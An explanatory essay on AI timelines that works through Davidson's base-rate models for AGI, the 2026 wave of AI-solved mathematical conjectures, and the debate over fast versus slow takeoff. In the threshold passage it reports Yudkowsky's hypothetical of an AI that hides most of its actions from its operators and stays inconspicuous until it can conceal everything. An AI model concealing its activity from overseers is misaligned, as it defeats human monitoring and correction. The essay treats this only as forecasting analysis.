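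The list is therefore better evidence that research can achieve a great deal in a century than that AGI should take about 75 years. Davidson uses it partly in this way, arguing that it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in 100 years. He therefore sets a floor of 1/3000 for the first-trial probability. Taken at face value, the waits suggest a probability between 1/100 and 1/50, and he uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate.

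### The failures missing from the list

The list also suffers from survivorship bias. Davidson thought of each field in the table because it had produced a major success. Someone choosing ambitious projects at the outset would also have chosen many that failed.

*Overview*, a guide to a dataset on how new research fields develop, shows what a sample less skewed toward successes might look like. The dataset covers ten technologies chosen for being important and ambitious. They include RNA vaccines, which came into mass use during the COVID-19 pandemic, but also fusion reactors, manufacturing with atomic precision, and treatments to undo the damage of aging, none of which has had a major success yet. The dataset records when each field became self-sustaining, not when it reached its goal, so it can't improve estimates of how long ambitious technologies take to succeed.

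Davidson allows for survivorship bias by dividing the first-trial probability by three, which helps bring his conservative estimate to 1/300. He is also cautious because AGI may be harder than anything in the table, and because it may arrive as thousands of specialized systems that need several separate breakthroughs.

The eleven waits add up to 860 years, or one success every 78 years. If three similar projects had failed for every one that succeeded, and each had gone on for about as long, there would be roughly one success every 313 years. So an estimate of 1/300 a year is about right if a quarter of comparable projects succeed. Davidson didn't have a list of the failures, so the true share is unknown.

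He gives two reasons to think AGI is more like the successes. The first is that most experts consider it feasible, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible. The second is that a serious field is unlikely to keep working for decades on something hopeless, so continued research is encouraging. This second reason is not very strong, since physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without producing a commercial power plant.

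### Three other reference classes

We can also check a method for forecasting AGI by applying it to the other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If it gives AGI a high chance, it should give similar projects a high chance too, and together these may imply an implausible number of successes. Davidson supposes that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies. If each had a 1% chance of arriving each year, about one would arrive every decade, but he expects fewer than half that many.

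Davidson's expectation implies a yearly chance of at most 1/200 for each technology. The first-trial probability could have been higher, because the chance falls with each year of failure. Davidson caps it at 1/100, or at 1/300 if we expect fewer than one such technology every 40 years. He puts very little weight on the exact numbers, since both the count of ten technologies and the expected rate of success are guesses.

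Past transformations of work and society provide a different ceiling on the probability of AGI, since AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. Davidson assumes that history contains two such developments and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This puts the first-trial probability below 1/130. This approach gives weight to the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, but the ceiling could easily be wrong because it rests on only two cases, and neither may be comparable to AGI.

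The remaining class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data and suggests about 1/170, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
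| Past transformative developments | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson weighs these informally and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If he had to choose one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

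### From 1/300 to a date

With N = 300, 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is:

1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

Epoch AI's summary mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. The 4% is the resulting chance over 16 years, while the first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%. If the first year of research had a 4% chance of success, the same formula would give about 15% by 2036.

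We can now move the starting point to the end of 2026, when there are 70 years of failure and ten years left:

1 − 369/379 = 2.6%

Most of this drop comes from the nearer deadline. Over a 16-year window ending in 2042, the chance is still 4.2%, because the six additional failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

AI systems improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but the model would give the same 2.6% if every experiment in those six years had failed, because it updates only on whether anyone built AGI. The 2.6% is therefore a prior adjusted for the later date, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast that takes recent progress into account.

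The table applies the formula to other first-trial probabilities. The top row is Laplace's rule.

| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years of research | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | Year in which the chance reaches 50%, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 20% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% | 2145 |
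| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |

The dates in the last column are late because the model has a very long tail. Each year of failure makes AGI look harder, so the model's yearly chance of success keeps falling. At 1/300, there is an 11% chance that 2,500 years of research won't be enough, and the average wait is infinite. It wouldn't be sensible to forecast AGI in 2395, and Davidson mainly uses the model for the next few decades. At 1/300, the chance of AGI reaches 10% in 2067.

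The table also shows that failure so far is a weak reason to dismiss AGI. Someone who starts with a 1/1000 annual chance and ignores the 64 failures gets a 1.6% chance by 2036. Counting the failures only lowers it to 1.5%, so nearly all of the skepticism comes from the starting estimate. Davidson concludes that a forecaster who in 2020 gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years from the start, unless they had evidence from outside the model.

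### Counting effort instead of years

Defining a trial as a calendar year gives 1960, when only a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses a percentage because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort AGI needs. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

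He sets the first-trial probability so that a typical field gets the same result as before. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while his preferred estimate for AI, from the number of published papers, is about 11%. AI therefore goes through roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40:

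1 − 459/499 = 8%

Faster growth means more past failures as well as more future attempts. The future attempts matter more here because the first-trial probability was so low that the failures are not very surprising. Estimates of the growth rate for AI range from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 3% and 11%.

A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. Davidson's count starts with the computation that one dollar could buy in 1956 and ends in 2020 with GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumes that computation will become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion. He calls the lower one conservative. It is only about 22 times the cost of GPT-3, whereas spending rose more than tenfold every two years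 from 2012 to 2018.

He then has to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. He uses an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computation needed had therefore halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled. If one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and about 13% with the higher.

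Davidson also tries three estimates that compare AI training with biology:

- **A human lifetime.** There is a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. GPT-3 used about a third of that. The chance by 2036 is 12%, averaged over the two spending levels.
- **Evolution.** The 50% point is at 10^41 operations, a rough estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. But the clock starts only at 10^21, enough to run a brain for two weeks. The chance by 2036 is about 17%.
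- **An even spread.** AGI has an 80% chance of needing between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, and each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be the one that produces it. The chance by 2036 is 22%.

The evolutionary estimate gives a higher chance than the lifetime one, even though it requires vastly more computation, because it starts counting trials so late that hardly any had failed by 2020. The lifetime estimate gave AGI a good chance of arriving by then, so it has to be marked down. An even spread also behaves differently from the rest of the model, because each failure leaves fewer possibilities before the end point and so makes the next tenfold increase in computation more likely to produce AGI.

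Davidson weights the three biological estimates and the one from image recognition equally and gets about 15%. He doesn't literally believe the biological comparisons, and they involve the kind of reasoning about how AI works that he set out to avoid. The 15% is therefore less of an outside view than the 4% or the 8%.

### Combining the estimates

Davidson combines the models by giving each an initial weight and then updating the weights on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Models that gave AGI by then a high probability lose the most influence. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gave a 61% chance of no AGI by 2020, and 1/1000 gave 94%. If both start with equal weight, the update leaves 39% on the first and 61% on the second.

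His central estimate starts with weights of 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% on AGI being impossible. The result is 7.5%, which he reports as 8%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
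| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also assumes later start dates and faster growth in effort. Davidson considers both ends quite extreme, because each combines several independent assumptions that shift the estimate in the same direction. But the range reflects only the inputs he chose, so someone who prefers other reference classes could get an estimate outside it.

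According to Epoch AI's summary, the central estimate from Davidson's model reaches a 10% probability in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century. The summary describes these as dates for transformative AI, although the model is about AGI.

Davidson also calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. This drop is larger than the calendar model shows over a similar period because he expected effort and computation to grow quickly, so the model behind this estimate counts many attempts in those five years.

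### Steps, nearness and judgment

An obvious objection to all these models is that they treat research as a series of independent draws. AGI may need many separate abilities, and each year's work builds on the last. If so, AGI was practically impossible in 1957 and became more likely later, whereas the basic model makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive.

Davidson replies with a version of the model in which AGI has several parts, each with its own waiting time. He keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, so adding parts changes only the likely timing of success. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with 100. It rises because adding parts moves probability from the early years, which have already passed without AGI, to later ones.

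The reply works only if we don't know how many parts are left. If we apply Laplace's rule to each part and know that exactly two remain, each has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing both is 4%. With three left, it is 0.8%. These chances would be the same even if researchers had already completed 997 parts out of 1,000, because the model assumes that completing some parts doesn't change the chance of completing the others. That is hard to believe, since a method that solves many problems will often help with the next. The answer depends more on whether the remaining obstacles are related than on how many parts there were originally.

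A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects the idea of a first trial altogether. There was no clear-cut first attempt at AGI, the commenter argues, and its chance of success would tell us nothing about later attempts anyway. Davidson's report has an answer to the first half of this. We can forget about trials and treat the model as a direct guess about the total time AGI will take. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI first arrives in year n of research is:

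(N − 1) ÷ [(N + n − 2) × (N + n − 1)]

He argues that other curves expressing similar beliefs about the difficulty of AGI would change the chance by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, if the yearly chance stayed at 1/300 no matter how many years passed without AGI, the chance by 2036 would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. He admits that he hasn't proved this in general. The second half of the commenter's objection is harder to answer, because it is a doubt about whether we can learn anything useful about AGI from past projects.

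The model's most serious limitation is that it ignores how close AI is to AGI. Davidson accepts this and says that for some people, how close AI is will be the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. The same omission can make the figures too low once systems are much closer. He advises against relying on this kind of prior when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip. The prior deserves more weight the less we trust measurements of AI progress.

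Finally, the choice of reference classes is subjective, as Davidson repeatedly says. He picked these four partly because he could get numbers from them. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Most of those ambitions are still unfulfilled, so using them would give a much lower first-trial probability. Davidson would answer that no serious scientific field is trying to achieve them. That is a fair reason to give them less weight, but it doesn't settle how much less.

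Testing the method on the past would reduce the role of judgment. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying the method to each, and checking how often the forecasts were right. He hadn't done this when he published the 8% estimate, so the method had no track record.

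## How long mathematical conjectures stayed open, before and after AI

Davidson's method had no track record in 2021, but one of his four reference classes has since been severely tested. His figure of about 1/170 a year for notable mathematical conjectures comes from data that AI Impacts collected before AI could do research mathematics. In 2026, AI systems began resolving dozens of famous open problems, so we can check how well a base rate drawn from human work predicted the pace of solutions once humans no longer did most of the solving.

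### A half-life of 117 years

In 2014, AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and, in some cases, settled. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses these dates to plot a survival curve, which shows the fraction of conjectures still open a given number of years after they were posed.

A survival curve has to include conjectures that are still open, because averaging only the settled ones would make the typical wait look too short. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool. For each age at which a conjecture was settled, it takes the fraction of conjectures open until then that stayed open, and multiplies these fractions together. An open conjecture counts up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

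For example, suppose one of ten conjectures is resolved at age 20, and two others are still open but only 30 years old. One of the remaining seven is resolved at age 50. The estimated share still open after 50 years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the real data closely:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

A half-life of 117 years implies a constant hazard rate of ln 2 ÷ 117, or about 1/170 a year. Under this exponential model, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one that has been open for a year. With the same half-life, Davidson's formula, in which the yearly chance keeps falling, would leave more than 13% of conjectures open after 750 years, while the exponential leaves about 1%. Bergal's curve reaches zero at 750 years, which is closer to the exponential's prediction. But the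 far end of the curve rests on few conjectures, and Bergal had to leave the zero point out of the fit because the spreadsheet couldn't take its logarithm.

People may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually settled it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make the estimate too long for ordinary problems. Bergal doesn't estimate the size of either bias, so the true half-life could be longer or shorter than 117 years.

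A collection of less famous problems gives a much higher rate. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website listing problems left behind by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or about 67 a year. Roughly 700 problems were open, so the yearly rate was nearly 10%, 16 times the rate for the conjectures on Wikipedia. Part of this difference comes from late record-keeping, because mathematicians had solved some of the 111 problems years before the website listed them as solved. Many of the problems were also obscure, and some may have stayed open mainly because few people had looked at them.

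### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

People began testing AI on the problems on Bloom's website. These vary widely in difficulty, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done relatively well. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that AI had solved one of the problems. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January, Barreto and Price had solved a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

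The companies soon tried the same thing on a larger scale. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open. It solved 4 and found forgotten solutions to 9 more. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August.

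The largest release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came on 6 October. Its 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results, all came from one unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years, according to *The Mathocalypse* by her husband, Aaronson (2026). The model also solved a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

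Another of the results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks after the weaker result, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

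### Counting the famous problems

To measure a rate, we need a set of problems and a count of how many were resolved, not just a list of spectacular results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

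Ranking by mentions is a reasonable way to choose the problems. Most papers that mention an old problem appeared before the wave, so the list would have been hard to tailor to what AI turned out to be good at. The ranking favors famous problems, but so does Wikipedia, which makes the comparison with Bergal's curve fairer.

The two sources also roughly agree about the years before 2026. Bergal's curve predicts that about 18 of 100 conjectures will be resolved in 34 years, and djbinder's comparison implies at most 31 from 1992 to 2025. Both imply that a famous problem has a less than 1% chance of being resolved in a given year.

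Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results, even though computers can search through huge numbers of cases and a single exception is enough to refute a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

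### The problems that OpenAI's model didn't solve

According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions, the model solved about 234 problems, or 6%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs in the first few days, too few to change these percentages.

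The model's average result took as much computing power as about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly price this at $100 to $1,000 per result. All 372 results together took the equivalent of about 46 days, not counting failed attempts. Some problems got far more computing power, such as the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI did not use its standard procedure. The 9% success rate therefore reflects mostly short attempts, and longer ones might have solved more problems.

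The rate also depends on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. They also checked the October results against ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by importance, comparing problems in pairs. The results cover 90 of the 500, or 18%. So the model did better on this list than on the 4,000 as a whole, which at least suggests that it wasn't solving only easy problems.

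### The size of the break in years

None of these sources converts the wave into years of progress, but the arithmetic is simple. On Bergal's curve, the share of open problems that should fall within t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/117)

For half a year, this gives 0.3%, or 0.3 resolutions per 100 problems. The actual number was 32, about a hundred times as many. To find how long the old rate would have needed, we set the share to 32% and solve for t:

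t = 117 × log2(1 ÷ 0.68) = 65 years

The count for 1992 to 2025 gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on Wikipedia or on an exponential curve. Fewer than 32 conjectures were resolved in those 34 years, so at that pace 32 would have taken more than 34 years. If djbinder chose 1992 because it was the earliest starting year that kept the count below 32, the true figure is probably not much more than 34 years.

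Subtracting the half-year that passed leaves about 65 years on the first estimate and at least 33.5 on the second. Both are moderate discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale. On Bergal's curve, 45 of the 100 problems would have had to be solved for the discontinuity to count as large.

We can apply the same formula to OpenAI's October release alone.

| What fell | Old rate | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
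| 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems, in six months | Half-life of 117 years | 65 |
| The same 32 problems | Pace of 1992–2025 | More than 33 |
| 90 of ProofAtlas' 500 problems, in the October release | Half-life of 117 years | 33 |
| 372 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI's model attempted | Half-life of 117 years | 16 |
| The 234 full solutions among them | Half-life of 117 years | 10 |

The last two rows are the least reliable, because we don't know how quickly people would have solved those 4,000 problems without AI. If they resemble the Erdős problems on Bloom's website, where people used to solve close to 10% a year, the 372 results equal only about one year of progress without AI. The first two rows are better evidence because they concern problems that many people knew about and had failed to solve.

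The break also looks robust relative to the human record. At a rate of just under one resolution a year, we would expect a year with four every few decades, but the chance of even five in six months is less than one in 7,000. No plausible extrapolation from 1992 to 2025 would have given 32. Someone following AI rather than the list of open problems might have been less surprised, since AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025.

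### Jump or change of slope

Solving 32% of the problems in six months corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months instead of 117 years. If that pace continues, the solving rate will have risen permanently by a factor of about 130, which is a change of slope. If AI has instead solved the problems it can and the rest stay open for decades, the graph will show a jump followed by roughly the old pace. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to start a new trend only after a second surprising data point, which here would be the count for the next six months.

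The year's success rates fit a fast rise over months better than a single jump. DeepMind's teams solved 0.6% of the problems they tried in January and 2.5% in May, and OpenAI's model got results on 9% in October. The systems and problems differed, so these rates are only a rough guide to the trend. The October release makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because OpenAI published on one day what its model had found over at least two weeks.

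Another reason for caution is that most of AI Impacts' historical trends track records that a single success can break, such as the longest bridge. A count of solved problems, by contrast, rises sharply only when many separate attempts succeed. The closest comparison in AI Impacts' collection is the number of books produced in Europe, where the clearest effect of the printing press was also a faster growth rate.

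A break like this would be hard to see in a survival curve, because the curve sorts conjectures by age and not by date. The unit distance conjecture had been open for 80 years when it was resolved, the Riemann hypothesis for 167 and Aaronson's problem for 19. According to Bergal's curve, 62%, 37% and 89% of conjectures stay open at least that long, so none of these waits is surprising, but it is surprising that all three ended in the same year. Adding the results of 2026 would lower the curve a little at many different ages, and it would look like an ordinary curve with a shorter half-life.

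### Why the old rate stopped working

The 1/170 figure was a decent estimate of how often people solved famous problems, but it didn't measure how inherently hard the problems were. A conjecture could stay open for a century because it needed an enormous amount of work, or because the few people with the right skills were busy with something else. OpenAI's model could try 4,000 problems in a short time and use methods from distant fields on each. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, for instance, came from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to that problem before.

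Davidson measures effort instead of calendar years in some versions of his model. Doing so here would help in principle, because a year in which machines attempt thousands of problems would count as many more trials than a year of human work. But a forecaster in 2020 would still have had to predict when AI would become good enough for its attempts to count as trials, and the history of conjectures gives no evidence about that. Sempere placed a similar condition on his prior for jumps, which he thought might apply only while humans do the research.

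The old rate may not return even for problems that are hard for AI. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. If many others do the same, people will put less effort into the remaining problems, and the historical rate will no longer describe what they would achieve without AI.

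Mathematics is only one field, and it is unusually well suited to AI. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, an attempt needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. When Aaronson wrote about the Unique Games Conjecture the day after the release, a computer had already checked the proof but apparently no human had understood it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. New drugs and aircraft have no equivalent of Lean, so even if AI proposed designs just as quickly, people would still have to test them in the physical world.

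## Reasons to expect AI to follow or break the historical pattern

The historical rate of jumps could be a poor guide to AI progress if AI differs from earlier technologies in a relevant way. Similarly, the rate at which people solved famous conjectures stopped being a good guide once AI did most of the solving. AI Impacts published a review of the proposed differences in 2018 and last updated it in 2020. It wasn't convinced by any of them but considered the question open, because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

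Much of the disagreement is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He expects a slow takeoff, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

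### A slightly worse version usually comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short version of his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues for continuity from two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. If both are true, weaker systems will transform the world before anyone builds the most powerful one.

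AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect the same thing. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters a second, and today's guns reached only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed would then jump, but so would the price, so buyers wouldn't suddenly get a much better deal. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since its cost-effectiveness didn't clearly jump. But the argument assumes that people can see a threshold coming, and most physicists didn't foresee the bomb's.

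Yudkowsky disputed the second premise in his September 2021 exchange with Christiano. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nothing like 10% of the impact, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It contained little that was new to AI, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go.

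Christiano answered that earlier Go programs were often written by a single programmer, and that progress sped up when a large laboratory took over. Even then, he thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead. Such leaps should be harder in a field where thousands of people have already made the easy improvements. But this reply applies only to the crowded parts of AI, and Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might come from a neglected one, where someone could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

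### Averaging and bottlenecks

Progress in a large field comes from many teams working on different problems, so one team's breakthrough may barely affect overall progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, relies partly on this argument.

Suppose progress is the sum of k independent contributions, each with an average size of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The total averages kμ. Its standard deviation is only σ√k, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. Relative to the average, the spread is:

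σ√k ÷ kμ = (σ ÷ μ) ÷ √k

If the standard deviation of each contribution equals its mean, the relative spread of total progress is 100% with one contribution, 50% with four, 10% with 100 and 1% with 10,000. Twice the expected progress would be two standard deviations above the mean with four contributions, but ten with 100, which is practically impossible. Improvements in AI often multiply rather than add, but the same reasoning works if we add their logarithms.

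The formula doesn't hold if the contributions tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they depend on the same idea. If the correlation between any two is 0.1, the relative spread never falls below √0.1, or 32%, however many contributions there are. Shah and colleagues claim only that progress on different problems is at least partially uncorrelated.

Unequal contributions also weaken the argument. If one of 100 contributions provides half the expected gain, the total varies about as much as if there were only four equal contributions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested improvements to language models at small scales and found that a handful of them produced most of the gains. Counting research teams or papers therefore overstates how smooth progress should be.

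Still, even a very important idea may add only a few years' worth of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was equivalent to having seven times as much computing power. All algorithmic advances over nine years were equivalent to about 20,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer supplied about 20% of the gains, or nearly two years of progress. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump, though the true figure could be higher because the transformer may also have made it easier to use more computing power.

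Averaging works when one improvement can substitute for another, but when a task needs every part to work, the weakest part limits the whole task. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing. The project still takes at least ten hours, so it becomes at most ten times faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

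The same arithmetic can also support a jump. If AI later takes over nine of the last ten hours, the project becomes ten times faster again, and the speedup from removing the final hour has no obvious upper limit. Christiano replies that just before people drop out entirely, AI will already be able to do the whole job slightly worse without them, so they will be improving the result only modestly. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses.

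### Missing insights, apes and thresholds

One argument for a jump is that general intelligence may be simple. If it depends on a single algorithm, researchers might find that algorithm in one step, and because general intelligence is so valuable, the step could be enormous. Evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, which may be a sign that it is simple. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions. Researchers may also have the algorithm already, in which case further progress would mostly come from running it on more hardware, which people can add gradually.

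Yudkowsky compared the missing insight to a technique without which an AI system doesn't work at all. Christiano agreed that individual projects constantly depend on such techniques, but not projects at the frontier, where people have already tried the easy fixes. In another of the 2021 conversations, with colleagues, about whether big industries still contain valuable secrets, Christiano thought that small ideas rarely had big effects without a lot of further work, and that this pattern held more reliably as more people searched.

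Christiano considers the comparison with apes the best argument for a jump. As Ngo summarizes it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which was very fast by earlier standards, so AI may at some point improve very quickly too.

Christiano replies that evolution selected individuals for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or engineering, and that the power of human groups was almost a side effect. AI developers, he argues, will make each system as useful as they can, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share inventions.

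Yudkowsky argues that adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape produced a brain that could chip hand axes and, much later, design nuclear power plants. He concludes that, whatever evolution was selecting for, there must be designs in which a small change unlocks many abilities at once, and that AI researchers could stumble on one. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes probably existed but asks why human designers would fail to find them. The crux seems to be when researchers find these changes. Progress will look gradual if they find each powerful change while their systems are still weak, but one they miss until everything else is in place could cause a jump.

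A more general version of the same worry is that AI could reach a threshold, like the range airplanes needed to cross the Atlantic. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators, and so has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for a jump, and suggest that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock several abilities together. But they expect the effect to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump.

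A sudden rise in spending could produce a jump without any new insight. Yudkowsky imagined an exciting result persuading a company's board to spend $100 million scaling up a prototype. Christiano agreed that surges matter, and said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if investment went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. But he expected investment to grow earlier and more gradually, leaving less room for a surge at the end. Yudkowsky doubted that this investment would come at all, because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning enough to attract it.

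AI Impacts considers several other arguments and finds them weak.

| Argument for a jump | Reply |
|---|---|
| Once one AGI exists, people can copy it cheaply, so the total amount of machine intelligence leaps. | The copies replace many copies of slightly worse software, as when a new audio player replaces an old one. |
| An AI must match people at every part of a job before it replaces them, and by then it will be far better at some parts. | People can use the stronger skills earlier, as drivers use computer navigation. This doesn't work for every skill. |
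| A new technology can start at a high level. The first airplane was already 40 feet wide. | If the measure were important, some broader and older measure, such as the ability to make a profit, would have to jump too. |
| AI becomes much more valuable once it is slightly better than people. | People differ in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks. |

### Feedback that steepens the curve

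AI can speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. This feedback may accelerate progress, but it doesn't imply that progress will jump. AI Impacts notes that each step would be only a little faster than the one before, even if the whole process eventually looked like a jump to people living through it.

In a scenario Christiano described, AI doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into one year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. This is hyperbolic growth, like that of the Royal Navy's ships before 1860. A forecaster who extended an exponential trend would keep seeing jumps, but would see none if they had fitted the right hyperbola instead.

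Whether the intervals shrink depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a model in which AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power. If A is the efficiency of AI software, then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

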